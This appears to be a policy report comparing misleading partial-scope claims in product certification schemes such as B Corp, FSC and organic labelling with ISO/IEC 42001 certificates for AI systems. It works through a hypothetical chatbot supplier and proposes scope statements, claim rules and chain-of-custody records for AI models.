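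Retail Brew's *Why Dr. Bronner's is dropping its coveted B Corp certification* (2025) reports that Nespresso scored 84.3, barely above the pass mark of 80, while Dr. Bronner's scored 206.7, the highest in the scheme's history. The logo is the same for both companies, so a shopper who sees only the logo cannot tell which scored higher. But the median score among applicants was 50.9, so even Nespresso did much better than a typical applicant.

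Other criticism concerns Nespresso's parent company, Nestlé. The Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023) mentions the World Health Organization's decades of criticism of how Nestlé and other companies market breast-milk substitutes. Nestlé's head of public affairs pointed to Nespresso's work on farming, recycling and carbon emissions. That work is relevant to Nespresso's certificate, but not to a complaint about infant formula, which Nespresso doesn't sell.

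Nespresso also told the BBC that its certification was "an acknowledgement of our long-standing commitment to sustainability". AI companies used the word "commitment" similarly when they announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Nespresso at least attributed the commitment to itself, the company that B Lab had assessed, so its statement gave customers no reason to attribute it to Nestlé as well.

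B Lab replied to Dr. Bronner's that it remained committed to its mission and that improvement was "a journey rather than a destination". It told FoodPrint that it had been working with its members to strengthen the standards (*Dr. Bronner's dumped its B Corp certification. Was it the right move?*). It has since replaced its single pass mark, which required no minimum score in any particular area, with requirements that vary by company size and sector (Linklaters, *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*).

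This answers part of the complaint, because a company should find it harder to use good recycling to make up for poor treatment of workers. But a shopper learns nothing about Nestlé from stricter requirements for Nespresso alone. B Lab would also have to set conditions for the parent company or state on the label that it had not assessed the parent.

### Which abuse resembles a partial-scope AI certificate

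Larkin's certificate resembles Partners' Blend much more than Constant's grain. Constant made false claims about the grain he sold, which an investigator could have proved with his sales records and a map of his fields. Nestlé made Partners' Blend from fair-trade beans and sold it as fair-trade coffee. Tracing every bean back to El Salvador or Ethiopia would presumably have supported the advertisement without answering the campaigners' complaint.

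Larkin's retailer is like a shopper who sees the advertisement for Partners' Blend and buys ordinary Nescafé, believing the same rules apply to it. Better tracing would do little to correct that belief. To correct it, Larkin would have to name what the auditors did not examine, or the certification scheme would have to set requirements for the other four systems.

AI companies could still commit the first kind of abuse. Larkin might put the chatbot's certificate number in a contract for the ranking tool, or a reseller might offer an altered chatbot as the certified one. Buyers would need a way to check that the system they receive is the one the auditors examined. Comparing sales with capacity could have exposed most of Constant's fraud, but it would not help here because Larkin can make as many copies of a certified chatbot as it can sell.

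## Scope statements and limits on claims

Larkin's sentence "Our AI management is independently certified" has to comply with Larkin's contract with its certification body and with the law on misleading advertising. If the certificate came with a logo like FSC's, the logo's owner could add stricter rules. Most of these rules forbid Larkin to suggest that the auditors examined all five systems, but few require it to name the systems the auditors did not examine. The law that deals most directly with partial claims covers only environmental claims made to consumers.

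### What the certificate has to state

Clause 8.2.2(f) of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to identify its scope by type of activity, product and service at each site, "without being misleading or ambiguous". The clause appears in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), slides from an accreditation body. The clause does not specify how detailed a scope statement must be. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* advises applicants to state their role (such as developer, provider or user of AI), their activities, the boundaries of their AI use and the statement of applicability.

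The company's role can matter as much as the product. LRQA (2025), a certification body, issued a certificate to ANS Group that covers "ANS's role as an AI User" of Copilot, along with support, consulting and training for customers who use AI. The wording is clear, but a customer who hears only that ANS has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could easily assume that it builds AI. The certificate published by Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products". This seems to mean AI tools used by the software's developers, and a customer would have to ask whether the certificate also covers AI features in the software.

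Small differences in the wording of a scope statement can change what a certificate covers. European Accreditation's *Question 37.15 Certification documents (8.2 of ISO 17021-1)* (2019), which concerns the quality standard ISO 9001, gives "design and manufacture of" and "manufacture of" as examples of clear scopes. If Larkin's certificate covered only "provision of" the chatbot, a buyer could not assume that the auditors had looked at how Larkin developed it.

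ISO/IEC 42006 links the scope to the list of controls, called the statement of applicability. According to the text in NABCB's checklist, this statement "defines the scope of certification", and each scope must have at least one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at least shows the statement's version number. An ISO 9001 certificate gives buyers less information. If some of that standard's requirements do not apply to a holder, the certification body records the reasons in its own file, and European Accreditation does not allow the certificate to mention them.

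These rules do not require a certificate to list what it leaves out. The scope "Development, provision and monitoring of Larkin's customer-service chatbot" is unambiguous, but the retailer has to notice that the ranking tool is missing. That is easy when the scope is one line and the supplier has five products, but much harder when the supplier sells two hundred services under similar names.

Some certificates carry warnings. Auditdata's certificate includes the notice about product labelling that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, and EY CertifyPoint states on Google Cloud's quality certificate that it gives no assurance about the organization's performance. Both warnings help readers who mistake a management-system certificate for a product test, but the retailer could not learn from either one that the ranking tool is out of scope.

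Readers may also see the certification body's advertising before its disclaimers. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* promotes certification that "strengthens AI governance, improves organizational accountability". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to keep their own advertising accurate, but such a general statement is hard to prove or disprove.

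### What the holder may say about it

According to IAS, clause 8.3.4 requires the certification body to prohibit the holder, by contract, from making misleading statements about its certification. The holder must not suggest that the certification body has certified a product, or that the certificate "applies to activities and sites that are outside the scope". If the certification body reduces the scope, the holder must change its advertising to match.

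Larkin might object that it never claimed the certificate covered *all* its AI management. That is a weak defense against a rule about implications.

Clause 8.3.1 requires that a certification mark and the text beside it leave "no ambiguity" about what has been certified and who certified it. European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* (2024) interprets the second part strictly. It considers a certification body called Global Certification Denmark A/S, which has sister companies around the world, and concludes that the body's clients may not just write "Certified by Global Certification", because readers could not tell which company they meant. If leaving out "Denmark" is too ambiguous, then a badge that reads "ISO 42001 certified" with no product or activity named beside it probably is too.

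Holders may not put the mark on a product or its packaging, but clause 8.3.3 lets them state there, or in accompanying information, that they have a certified management system. The statement must name the holder, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, but it need not give the scope. Larkin could therefore meet these requirements with a statement in the user guide for its ranking tool that leaves out the scope. The general ban on implying a wider scope would still apply, but someone would have to argue that Larkin had broken it.

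The clause also fits software badly because it treats packaging as something a person can remove without damaging the product. Presumably, a badge inside the chatbot's chat window is on the product and one on the sales page accompanies it, but certificate holders have to guess. Certification bodies could remove the uncertainty by writing rules for apps and websites.

If a holder misuses its certificate, the certification body has to act, for example by asking for a correction, suspending or withdrawing the certificate, publicizing the breach or going to court. However, it may not check for misuse until the first surveillance audit, up to a year after certification. NABCB's checklist shows that reviewing a holder's website and promotional material between audits is optional. By the time an auditor objects to an announcement, most of its audience will have seen it.

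Outsiders rarely learn how often certification bodies enforce these rules, because the certification body decides with the holder and the complainant whether to publish a complaint and its outcome. Published claims suggest that even companies with large legal departments do not always comply. Google states that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies Gemini's responsible development, and OpenAI describes its products as ISO/IEC 27001 certified. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the ban on implying that a product is certified, though two examples cannot show how common such wording is.

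### Approval before publication

FSC owns its name, initials and logo, so it can set conditions on their use. FSC (2026) put a new trademark standard into effect on 1 July 2026, and certificate holders have until 1 January 2029 to adopt it. A certificate holder may "only label and promote products that are included in its certification scope" and must submit every new use of the trademarks to its certification body before publishing it.

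A company can approve its own uses of the trademarks, instead of sending every use to the certification body, if it sets up an approved system. It must appoint someone to approve each use, make sure that person passes a course on the trademark rules, and keep records for five years. The company loses this option if it systematically fails to control its use of the trademarks.

When certified and uncertified products appear in the same promotional material, the holder must identify the certified ones. The accompanying guide from FSC (2026) recommends putting a trademark next to each certified product in a catalogue to avoid confusion about the others. Larkin's website would then have a mark beside the chatbot and none beside the other four systems. Visitors would see the contrast between certified and uncertified systems, as shoppers did between products in the food experiments. They can't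 see it from the phrase "our AI management".

Section 9 of the standard forbids holders to use the trademarks in a way that implies that FSC "endorses, participates in, or is responsible for" their activities outside the scope of certification. This ban is almost unchanged from an older one, and nearly the same words appear in both of the previous major versions, which FSC (2017) compared clause by clause. The new standard also forbids the trademarks in company names, product brands and website domain names. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could not use a certification scheme's name in its own name.

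The oldest of the three versions was more specific about placement, prohibiting FSC labels on the front cover of a brochure, at the top of a letterhead or "next to images of forest based products which are not FSC certified". The 2017 comparison shows no replacement for that clause. The current standard has a general rule against placing a trademark where it misleads readers about what it refers to. A general rule covers more cases, but anyone can check compliance with a specific one in seconds. For AI, specific rules might prohibit certification badges in website footers, on the first page of sales proposals and near pictures of uncertified products.

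Even FSC allows some broad claims. Certificate holders may advertise their status, and FSC's guide gives the example of an imaginary shop page with the words "We are FSC certified" above a coffee table. The table is certified, but if the shop also sold an uncertified chair, the same words could appear above the chair and mislead a customer. The guide's model statement for forest owners is safer: "Our FSC Forest Management Certification means that [forest name] is audited". The company has to name a forest, so a reader is less likely to assume that the claim covers all its land.

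ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of FSC's approval process. ISO does not let companies use its logo and asks them to write "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certified" instead of "ISO certified", but it does not review their announcements. Certification bodies could require approval in their contracts. The reviews would take little work, because a company like Larkin might publish only a handful of texts about its certificate each year and a reviewer would just have to compare them with the scope.

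The certificate holder pays the reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest. FSC's certification bodies have the same conflict, but FSC can itself suspend a company's right to use the trademarks. An AI scheme would need someone with similar power who does not depend on the holder's fees.

### Wording tied to a percentage

American organic rules link the permitted wording to the contents of the packet. Sellers calculate the organic share without counting water and salt:

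- "100 percent organic" means that every ingredient is organic.
- "Organic" requires at least 95%.
- From 70%, a packet may say "made with organic oats", for example, and name up to three ingredients or food groups, but it may not show the USDA seal.
- Below 70%, the seller may identify organic ingredients only in the ingredients list and give their percentage beside it.

If AI companies had to follow a similar rule, Larkin would fall into the lowest group, because its certificate covers only one of its five systems. It could mention the certificate in the chatbot's entry in a list of products, but not on its home page.

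It would then be tempted to change how it counts. If the chatbot brought in 75% of Larkin's revenue, a rule based on revenue would put Larkin in the "made with" group. For certified construction projects, FSC lets a company use the logo with a percentage claim only if the figure is at least 50%. Builders can measure wood by volume or cost, but AI systems have no comparable unit.

The retailer also needs to know whether Larkin's certificate covers the ranking tool, so the name of the certified system is more useful than a percentage. A percentage works for a cereal made with 70% organic ingredients because every packet contains that mixture, whereas the certificate either covers the ranking tool or doesn't.

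### What the law would reach

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Green Guides explain how the agency applies the law on deception to environmental claims. Section 260.6, reproduced in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, makes companies responsible for the claims readers reasonably take from a seal. A certificate "does not eliminate a marketer's obligation" to have evidence for all of those claims. If readers of Larkin's home page reasonably conclude that someone audited all five systems, a certificate for the chatbot is not enough evidence.

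One of the FTC's examples closely resembles Larkin's case. A lighting manufacturer puts the seal of the "EcoFriendly Building Association" in a sales brochure. The manufacturer is a member, but the association has never evaluated its lights. The brochure is deceptive because readers will probably think it has. The FTC suggests that the manufacturer state clearly that the association "has not evaluated this product". Larkin could likewise state that the auditors have not evaluated its ranking tool.

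The Guides also show when a link is enough. In another example, a window cleaner has a seal from a certifier that examined 35 environmental attributes. The seal may refer readers to a website for the details, but only because readers don't need them to avoid being misled. By this reasoning, Larkin could put its list of controls behind a link, but not the fact that the certificate covers only the chatbot. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refer readers to the certificate for the list of covered services, which is a problem if readers who don't open the certificate would assume that it covers more than it does.

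The Green Guides apply to sales between businesses, and the brochure in the lighting example was meant for the building industry. The guides do not cover claims about AI safety, and they are guidance, so the FTC must still prove that a claim breaks the law. But they are based on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers deception on any subject. In December 2024 the FTC used section 5 against IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software that other firms build into their products. IntelliVision had claimed without adequate evidence that the software had no gender or racial bias. The case concerned a performance claim rather than a certificate, but it shows that the FTC can act on an AI supplier's marketing even when the supplier sells through other businesses.

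The European Union has a more direct rule against partial claims. Under Directive (EU) 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, a company may not make an environmental claim about its entire business when the claim is true of only one activity. The directive gives the example of a company whose claim suggests it uses only renewable energy when several of its sites still use fossil fuels. Such claims are on the EU's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so authorities do not have to show that the claim would affect anyone's decision.

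A version of this rule for AI safety would almost automatically prohibit Larkin's sentence in consumer advertising. The existing rule does not prohibit it because the sentence is not about the environment. The directive also restricts labels that promote a company's social characteristics, which might include some badges for responsible AI. But that restriction requires the label to be based on a proper certification scheme, and Larkin's certificate could meet that requirement while covering only one system.

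An older entry on the same EU list may be more useful. It prohibits companies from falsely telling consumers that a public or private body has approved them or their product, and from advertising a real approval without following its terms. It is not limited to environmental claims. If Larkin advertised an app to consumers in a way that broke its certification body's publicity rules, that alone might make the advertisement illegal.

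None of these consumer rules would protect the retailer, because it is buying the ranking tool for its business. Directive 2006/114/EC prohibits advertising that misleads traders, but it has no list of automatically banned practices. Someone would have to show that Larkin's sentence was likely to deceive its readers and, as a result, either affect what they bought or harm a competitor. A rival that had paid to certify its own ranking tool might have more reason to bring the case than the retailer.

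In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) went further in October 2022 when it ruled against two HSBC posters from the previous autumn. One said the bank aimed to provide up to $1 trillion to help its clients move to net zero. The other said it was helping to plant two million trees. The ASA decided that people would take the posters to mean that HSBC was making a positive contribution to the environment overall, though it did not find either statement false. It also decided that the bank had left out important information about its own contribution to emissions. HSBC was still financing heavily polluting industries and expected to continue some coal financing until 2040.

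Under the reasoning in the HSBC case, even a claim that matches its certificate exactly, such as "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for our customer-service chatbot", could mislead if Larkin left out something important about the rest of its business. But the ASA knew about HSBC's financing, whereas the lack of an audit does not show that Larkin's ranking tool is harmful. The case against Larkin would be much stronger if the tool had failed an audit and Larkin had then advertised the chatbot's certificate as proof of its commitment to safety.

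The ASA's rules on misleading advertising apply to AI as well as banking, and they protect anyone likely to see an advertisement, including people at work. The retailer could therefore complain about Larkin's home page, but not about a press release, because the rules exclude press releases. Companies often announce certificates that way. The ASA cannot impose fines, and its main sanctions are to publish its decision and tell the company not to use the advertisement again.

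### Enforcement and unread scope statements

General bans on misleading advertising have not stopped companies from making doubtful claims. EU consumer law had prohibited misleading claims for more than a decade when the European Commission reported in January 2021 on a check of green claims online. National authorities had examined 344 claims that seemed dubious and concluded that 42% of them might be false or deceptive. The share among all green claims would be lower, since the check covered only suspicious ones. The more specific rule on partial claims has applied for only about ten weeks, too short a time to judge whether it works better.

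Enforcement can also be slow. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Many visitors to those websites would have relied on the seals years before the case ended. Informal enforcement may achieve more when a regulator controls the use of a term, as USDA does with "organic", since most of the organic cases it closed in 2023 ended in voluntary compliance.

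Another objection to scope statements is that hardly anyone will read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. That is probably too few to keep sellers honest for everyone else, as economists had suggested a few careful readers could.

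A scope statement is far shorter than a software license, and a company can require its purchasing staff to read it. The customers who asked about scope on forums could not find this information. Publishing scope statements would therefore help some professional buyers, even if most consumers ignored them.

For people who read only a company's claim, its wording matters more than the certificate. They would see the main limit in the headline "ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for our customer-service chatbot" but not in "Our AI management is independently certified", however carefully the certification body wrote the scope statement. Certification bodies would probably prevent more misunderstandings by checking headlines than by adding detail to certificates.

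### A worked announcement

Suppose that a certification body called Tarn Assurance has issued Larkin a certificate with this scope:

> The AI management system for the development, provision and monitoring of Larkin Chat, a customer-service chatbot, by the Chat team in Leeds, acting as an AI provider, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 3.

Larkin's marketing department writes a first draft of the announcement:

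> **Larkin's AI earns international safety certification**
>
> Larkin is now ISO certified for artificial intelligence. A rigorous independent audit found no issues, so customers across our range can be confident in how we build AI. "This underlines our commitment to safety," says our chief executive.

"Larkin's AI" and "customers across our range" make the certificate seem to cover five systems instead of one. "Safety certification" suggests that someone tested the chatbot's behavior, and "zero issues" sounds like the result of such a test. "ISO certified" could make readers think that ISO did the audit. The chief executive also takes credit for an audit whose scope mentions only the Chat team.

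A better version would be:

> Our ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificate from Tarn Assurance covers the management system that our Leeds team uses to develop, provide and monitor Larkin Chat, our customer-service chatbot, including how we review changes. It does not certify the chatbot itself or guarantee the accuracy of its answers. The auditors did not examine our applicant-ranking, fraud-detection, coding or skin-lesion products, or the AI tools that our own staff use. You can download the certificate and version 3 of our statement of applicability from this page.

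The headline and first sentence would probably be enough to satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1. The sentence about the other products goes beyond what that standard requires, but it would help the retailer most. Larkin may reasonably worry that it makes four good products look bad, since the food experiments found that an uncertified product can look worse beside a certified one. If certification bodies required every certificate holder to include the sentence, Larkin would at least not be at a disadvantage for being more open than its competitors.

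A buyer who has seen only the first draft can get most of the missing information by asking a few questions.

**Exclusions**

- Did the auditors examine how you manage the product we are buying? If not, why did you leave it out? Has it ever failed an audit?
- Which controls does your statement of applicability leave out, and why?

A lack of demand would be a harmless reason. A failed audit would be much more worrying, and the buyer should ask to see what Larkin has done about it.

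**Versions**

- What has changed in the product since the last audit, and did the change go through the certified process?
- Will we receive the same product that is named in the scope, or one that you or a reseller have adapted?

These questions are for buyers of the chatbot. A recent certificate date does not mean the auditors saw the current version, but Larkin should be able to produce the record of its own review.

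**Internal use**

- Which AI tools will your staff use with our data?
- Does the certificate cover your role as a user of AI, or only the systems you sell?

Schellman says organizations generally limit the scope to systems their customers use, since customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. A buyer should assume the scope leaves out internal tools unless it lists them. This could matter to the retailer even if Larkin certified the ranking tool, because a support engineer might paste job applications into an uncertified assistant.

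The retailer should get the answers in writing and put the important ones in the contract. If Larkin falsely states in the contract that auditors examined how it manages the ranking tool, the retailer can point to a broken promise without having to argue about what "our AI management" implied.

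## Chain-of-custody rules and how they would apply to AI

If Larkin promises in a contract to deliver the product that the auditors examined, the retailer needs a way to check that it did. Buyers of certified wood, grain and cocoa have the same problem, since they can't tell which forest a table came from by looking at it. Labels for these goods rely on a chain of custody, the records and controls that link a labelled product to its certified source through every owner and process.

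### Four ways to sell certified material

Suppose a mill buys 100 tonnes of wood, 60 of them from FSC-certified forests. The other 40 are "controlled wood", which comes from uncertified forests but meets minimum requirements meant to keep out illegal timber and wood from other unacceptable sources. A fifth of the wood becomes waste, so the mill makes 80 tonnes of board. The amount it can sell as certified depends on the method it uses. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical chocolate factory with the same quantities of Fairtrade and ordinary cocoa.

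| Method | What the company can sell as certified | What a buyer can conclude about one item |
|---|---|---|
| Physical segregation | 48 tonnes as "FSC 100%" | All of its wood came from certified forests |
| Percentage system | 80 tonnes as "FSC Mix 60%", but without a label | The mill's wood was 60% certified on average |
| Credit system | 48 tonnes with the "FSC Mix" label | The mill bought enough certified wood to make it |
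| Mass balance | 48 tonnes as Fairtrade | The factory bought enough Fairtrade cocoa to make it |

The mill can segregate the wood by storing it separately, processing it at different times or marking it. If workers mix the two kinds in a batch that the mill meant to keep separate, the whole batch takes the lower status and the mill can't label any of it.

Under the percentage system, FSC's current standard requires at least 70% for the FSC Mix label. The mill may state its 60% on invoices but may not label the boards. With 70 tonnes of certified wood, it could have labelled all 80 tonnes of board. It may also average its purchases over up to 12 months, so a single board can contain much less certified wood than the stated percentage.

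Under the credit system, the mill adds 48 tonnes to an account and deducts what it sells with the label. It chooses which boards to label, and some of them may contain no certified wood. Unused credits expire after 24 months. Factories under common ownership in one country or the eurozone can share an account if each contributes at least 10% of the credits it uses. The mill could therefore buy 6 tonnes of certified wood, get the rest of its credits from a sister mill and still label 48 tonnes.

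The credit system is a form of mass balance, which allows a company to mix certified and uncertified material as long as the quantity it sells as certified matches the certified quantity it bought. Fairtrade permits mass balance for cocoa and sugar. A Fairtrade chocolate bar made this way may contain beans from farmers outside the scheme, but the factory bought a matching quantity on Fairtrade terms. Buying the bar therefore still supports better pay for Fairtrade farmers, though a shopper who thinks she is eating their cocoa may be wrong.

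Mixing makes certification affordable for factories that cannot run two production lines. An earlier version of the standard, FSC (2007), lists helping companies enter the system and raise their share of certified material as a key objective. The drawback is that "FSC Mix" can mean either at least 70% certified wood on average or a matching purchase somewhere in the company's accounts, and shoppers can't tell which from the label's name.

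### Comparing both sides of a sale

Each year, an FSC-certified company must show that the quantity it sold as certified is consistent with what it bought, what it had in stock and how much it lost in processing. If the mill had labelled 70 tonnes under the credit system, it would have to explain the extra 22 tonnes. A dishonest mill could falsify its own summary, but making its customers' records match would be harder.

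Nobody compares those records routinely. Companies do not report their trade volumes to FSC, according to Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025), and auditors review each trader's invoices once a year. Phil Guillery, FSC's integrity director until 2021, says in Holst's *Former FSC Integrity Director* that auditors would check whether a supplier was certified but not whether the volumes matched.

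FSC compares trading records for selected products, which it calls transaction verification. FSC's *Supply Chain Integrity* says that certificate holders must submit their purchases and sales for a set period, through their certification bodies, to Assurance Services International (ASI), FSC's assurance partner. ASI looks for trading partners whose figures disagree, examines their documents, and recommends which companies FSC should block. FSC considers a claim false if the product was not eligible for certification, and treats a false claim as fraud if someone can prove it was intentional.

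The distinction matters because many mismatches have innocent explanations. FSC's *No false claims detected in African teak supply chains* (2025) reports that ASI examined 2022 data from 172 certificate holders and found several high-risk mismatches. Most were data errors. Some companies had sold certified teak without buying any that year because they were using stock acquired between 2008 and 2021.

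An investigation of birch plywood found misconduct, and FSC blocked four companies, according to FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025). One of them, Petek, had told its certification body that it sold no FSC products from 2021 to 2023, but three certificate holders reported buying FSC plywood from it. An auditor who looked only at Petek's books could easily have missed the discrepancy. FSC's *Tackling the supply chain fraud* reports that earlier charcoal investigations led to the termination or suspension of 21 companies' certificates.

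The same pattern appeared in takeaway food containers. ASI collected data from 710 certificate holders in 28 countries or regions, and FSC's *Preliminary findings of takeaway food container investigation* (2026) reports that some suppliers had declared no FSC sales although their customers had declared purchases. ASI has not yet established which of these cases involve false claims. Since January 2026, FSC's public database has listed companies that report no FSC sales, so a customer who has bought "certified" cups from one of them can spot the contradiction.

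### What still gets through

FSC chooses products it already has reason to worry about, so these investigations do not give a general rate of fraud. They are also slow. Peter Feilberg of the nonprofit Preferred by Nature told Mongabay that tracing paper records can take one to two years, by which time customers have the goods. He also said the method covers a "very, very tiny share" of the volume.

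Guillery estimates that 20–30% of FSC claims were false during his tenure and has seen no sign of improvement since. FSC (2025) calls this estimate outdated and says it lacks verified evidence. A current FSC official, speaking anonymously to Mongabay, thought the true figure was probably higher. All three have inside knowledge, but none has published data that would let an outsider calculate the share.

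Laboratory tests provide harder evidence but cover fewer products. Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) cites World Forest ID tests of 52 certified wood samples, 46% of which had an incorrect claim of origin. Forty-four of the samples were FSC-certified and the rest were PEFC-certified. Earthsight calculates that between 36% and 55% of the FSC samples had the wrong origin. That range is alarming, but 44 samples cannot represent everything FSC certifies. Such tests can also understate the problem, because they miss uncertified wood of the same species from the same country.

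FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a roadmap for a volume-control system among the motions for the October 2025 General Assembly. The version Mongabay saw calls for a study first and a vote on adoption in 2028. Separately, FSC (2026) plans to put a revised chain-of-custody standard into effect on 1 July 2027.

### Import certificates for organic food

The United States has gone further with organic imports. Under the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which USDA fully implemented on 19 March 2024, the exporter's certification body must issue an electronic certificate for each organic shipment before it leaves for the United States. The certificate has a unique number and, as USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) explains, contains the origin, quantity and type of product. Officials can compare it with the customs filing. (Randy Constant sold American grain, so import certificates would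 not have stopped him.)

*National Organic Program (NOP) Update* (Tucker, 2026) reports 302,599 import certificates between March 2024 and early December 2025. In 2025, 95% of certificates and customs filings matched. That is a good result for a new system, but a match shows only that the two documents agree, and the goods they describe may still not be organic.

The data have helped officials find violations. Irregular entries led them to two importers that had sold goods from China as organic without import certificates, and one could not show that its goods were organic. A second USDA *Organic Insider* reports that officials blocked more than 21 tons of pea protein at the port of Long Beach. One shipment had no valid certificate, and another tested positive for a prohibited substance. In 2025, officials also diverted 12,000 tonnes of products, worth about $7.7 million, from the organic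 to the ordinary market.

Importers of organic goods now face stricter consequences for a missing import certificate. Until October 2025, a certified importer whose goods arrived without one could remove the organic claims and sell the goods as ordinary food. According to CCOF's *NOP Import Certificate Reconditioning Update 2025* (2025), the importer must now re-export, donate or destroy them.

Documents would not have revealed every problem. In 2025 a laboratory found a prohibited substance on organic raspberries from a farm in Mexico, because the grower had used the same sprayer on non-organic onions without cleaning it properly. The farm was certified, and the quantities could have been plausible. Tucker also lists weaknesses in the system, including the way certification bodies carry out and interpret mass-balance exercises, their supervision of subcontractors, and incomplete data in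 USDA's database. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *USDA official* reports that a grain supplier remains sceptical that the government is stopping the fraud.

### Following Larkin's chatbot through the chain

An AI chain of custody would start with an exact description of what the auditors examined. Software has an advantage over wood here. Anyone with a copy of a file can calculate a short code from it, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. Larkin could keep a public record like this:

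> Larkin Chat 4.2 uses the model with hash 7c1e09ab (shortened), set 18 of the instructions and filters, and a tool that searches the customer's help pages. Tarn Assurance certified the management system under ISO/IEC 42001, statement of applicability version 3. The last change, on 3 March, made the wording on returns clearer and was classed as minor (log entry 212). Changes to the base model, training, tools or intended users need a new review.

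Whether a certificate remains valid after a change depends on what it covers. Larkin's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the Leeds team's work, while a product certificate would cover version 4.2 itself.

Suppose Larkin replaces the base model and releases version 5.0. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still applies if the Leeds team put the change through its certified process. The change log should record who tested the new version, what they found and who approved it. A product certificate for version 4.2 should expire on this material change, and version 5.0 should have none until someone tests it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would change their hash but shouldn't make the certificate expire, so the scheme needs to define a material change in advance. The certification body should write the definition, because Larkin would be tempted to call every change minor.

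Larkin may also license its base model from a supplier that updates the model without renaming it. An update could suddenly make Larkin's record wrong, so Larkin would need a contract that fixes the exact version or requires notice of changes.

Next, the retailer fine-tunes a copy of the chatbot by training it further on its old customer emails. This alters the model and could weaken safeguards that Larkin had tested. Larkin's certificate still describes how the Leeds team built the original, but it does not cover the retailer's training. A product certificate should no longer apply to the copy. The record should list the parent version, who trained the copy, the data they used and the new hash.

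FSC allows a certified company to keep some outside work within its certificate's scope. The company may send wood to an uncertified contractor if the contractor agrees to follow FSC's rules, keep the wood separate, keep records and accept audits by the company's certification body. Larkin could make a similar agreement with customers who fine-tune its chatbot. The scope statement would have to include that work, and the auditors would have to visit some of the customers.

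The retailer then connects its copy to the order system and lets the chatbot issue refunds. The model file has not changed since the fine-tuning, so its hash still matches and would not reveal this configuration drift. The record therefore also has to list the tools and what the chatbot may do with each. If the Leeds team added and reviewed the refund tool, Larkin's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still cover the team's work, but it does not cover a tool that the retailer connected by itself. Either way, a product certificate based on tests without the tool should not apply to the new configuration.

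Finally, a software firm called Pell builds Larkin Chat 4.2 into a booking system for hotels and advertises "ISO 42001-certified AI". Pell has no certificate, and Larkin's does not cover Pell's instructions, tools or monitoring. Pell could accurately write that its product contains Larkin Chat 4.2, developed under a management system that Tarn Assurance certified, and that nobody has audited Pell's own work. It should list the chatbot's version and configuration among the system's components. Pell would need its own certificate to claim more.

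Under FSC rules, if a seller at the end of the supply chain leaves the percentage or credit information off its sales documents, later companies may not put it back. An AI scheme could treat version numbers the same way. If Pell sold the booking system as containing "certified AI" without naming a version, a reseller could not restore the claim by guessing that the version was 4.2.

### When one certification builds on another

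A certification scheme can also build on an earlier certificate and inherit its scope. Microsoft's designation in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry for AI, for example, is tied to ISO/IEC 42001. If Larkin obtained a designation that took its scope from the chatbot certificate, both would cover only the chatbot. A buyer might take the designation as evidence that a different body had looked at the rest of the company.

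To prevent that, the listing for the second badge should repeat the scope of the first, give the certificate's number and expiry date, and link to the certificate. If Tarn Assurance reduced the scope or withdrew the certificate, the second badge should change on the same day, because it depends on the same audit.

Other companies also have to find out when a certificate is withdrawn. When a certification body suspends an FSC certificate, FSC updates the certificate's status in its public database, and the holder must notify its existing certified customers in writing within three days. Under the same rule, Larkin would have to notify the retailer and Pell, and Pell would have to notify its hotels. This would be easier for software than for timber, because Pell's product could check the certificate's status every day and stop displaying the badge once the certificate was no longer valid.

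These records need checking from both sides, as Petek's did. An auditor could ask Larkin which versions it had supplied and a sample of customers which versions they were running, then investigate any differences. When the chatbot runs on Larkin's servers, customers cannot calculate a hash, so the auditor would have to compare the server logs with the public record, preferably without notice.

### Why mass balance does not work for AI safety

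If Larkin handled 100 conversations, 60 with the certified version of its chatbot and 40 with a cheaper version that nobody had examined, mass balance would let it sell any 60 of them as certified. A customer who paid for certified service might get the cheaper version and a dangerous answer from it. Someone else getting the certified version without paying for it would not help that customer.

Mass balance works for Fairtrade cocoa because the benefit goes to the farmer, who is paid the same whichever bar contains the beans. It would not suit chatbots, because the benefit of a safe chatbot goes to the person using it. Customers want to know which version is answering them, and a claim such as "60% certified" would give them only the odds of reaching the certified one. If Larkin sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, either the certificate should cover both models or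 the log should record which model produced each answer.

Some claims about AI could use mass balance, because the benefit arises earlier in the supply chain. For instance, a company might promise to buy a certain number of hours of data labelling from firms that pay a decent wage. The workers would benefit no matter which model used their labels. Such a claim would be about working conditions, so it would not help anyone judge whether a model is safe.

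For safety, AI companies would need the equivalent of physical segregation, in which a certificate stays with an identified system and ends, or goes back for review, when that system changes in a way that matters. This would protect the chatbot's customers from altered copies and from resellers who use the certificate for systems it doesn't cover. It would also help a buyer of the applicant-ranking tool who asked for its record and found none.

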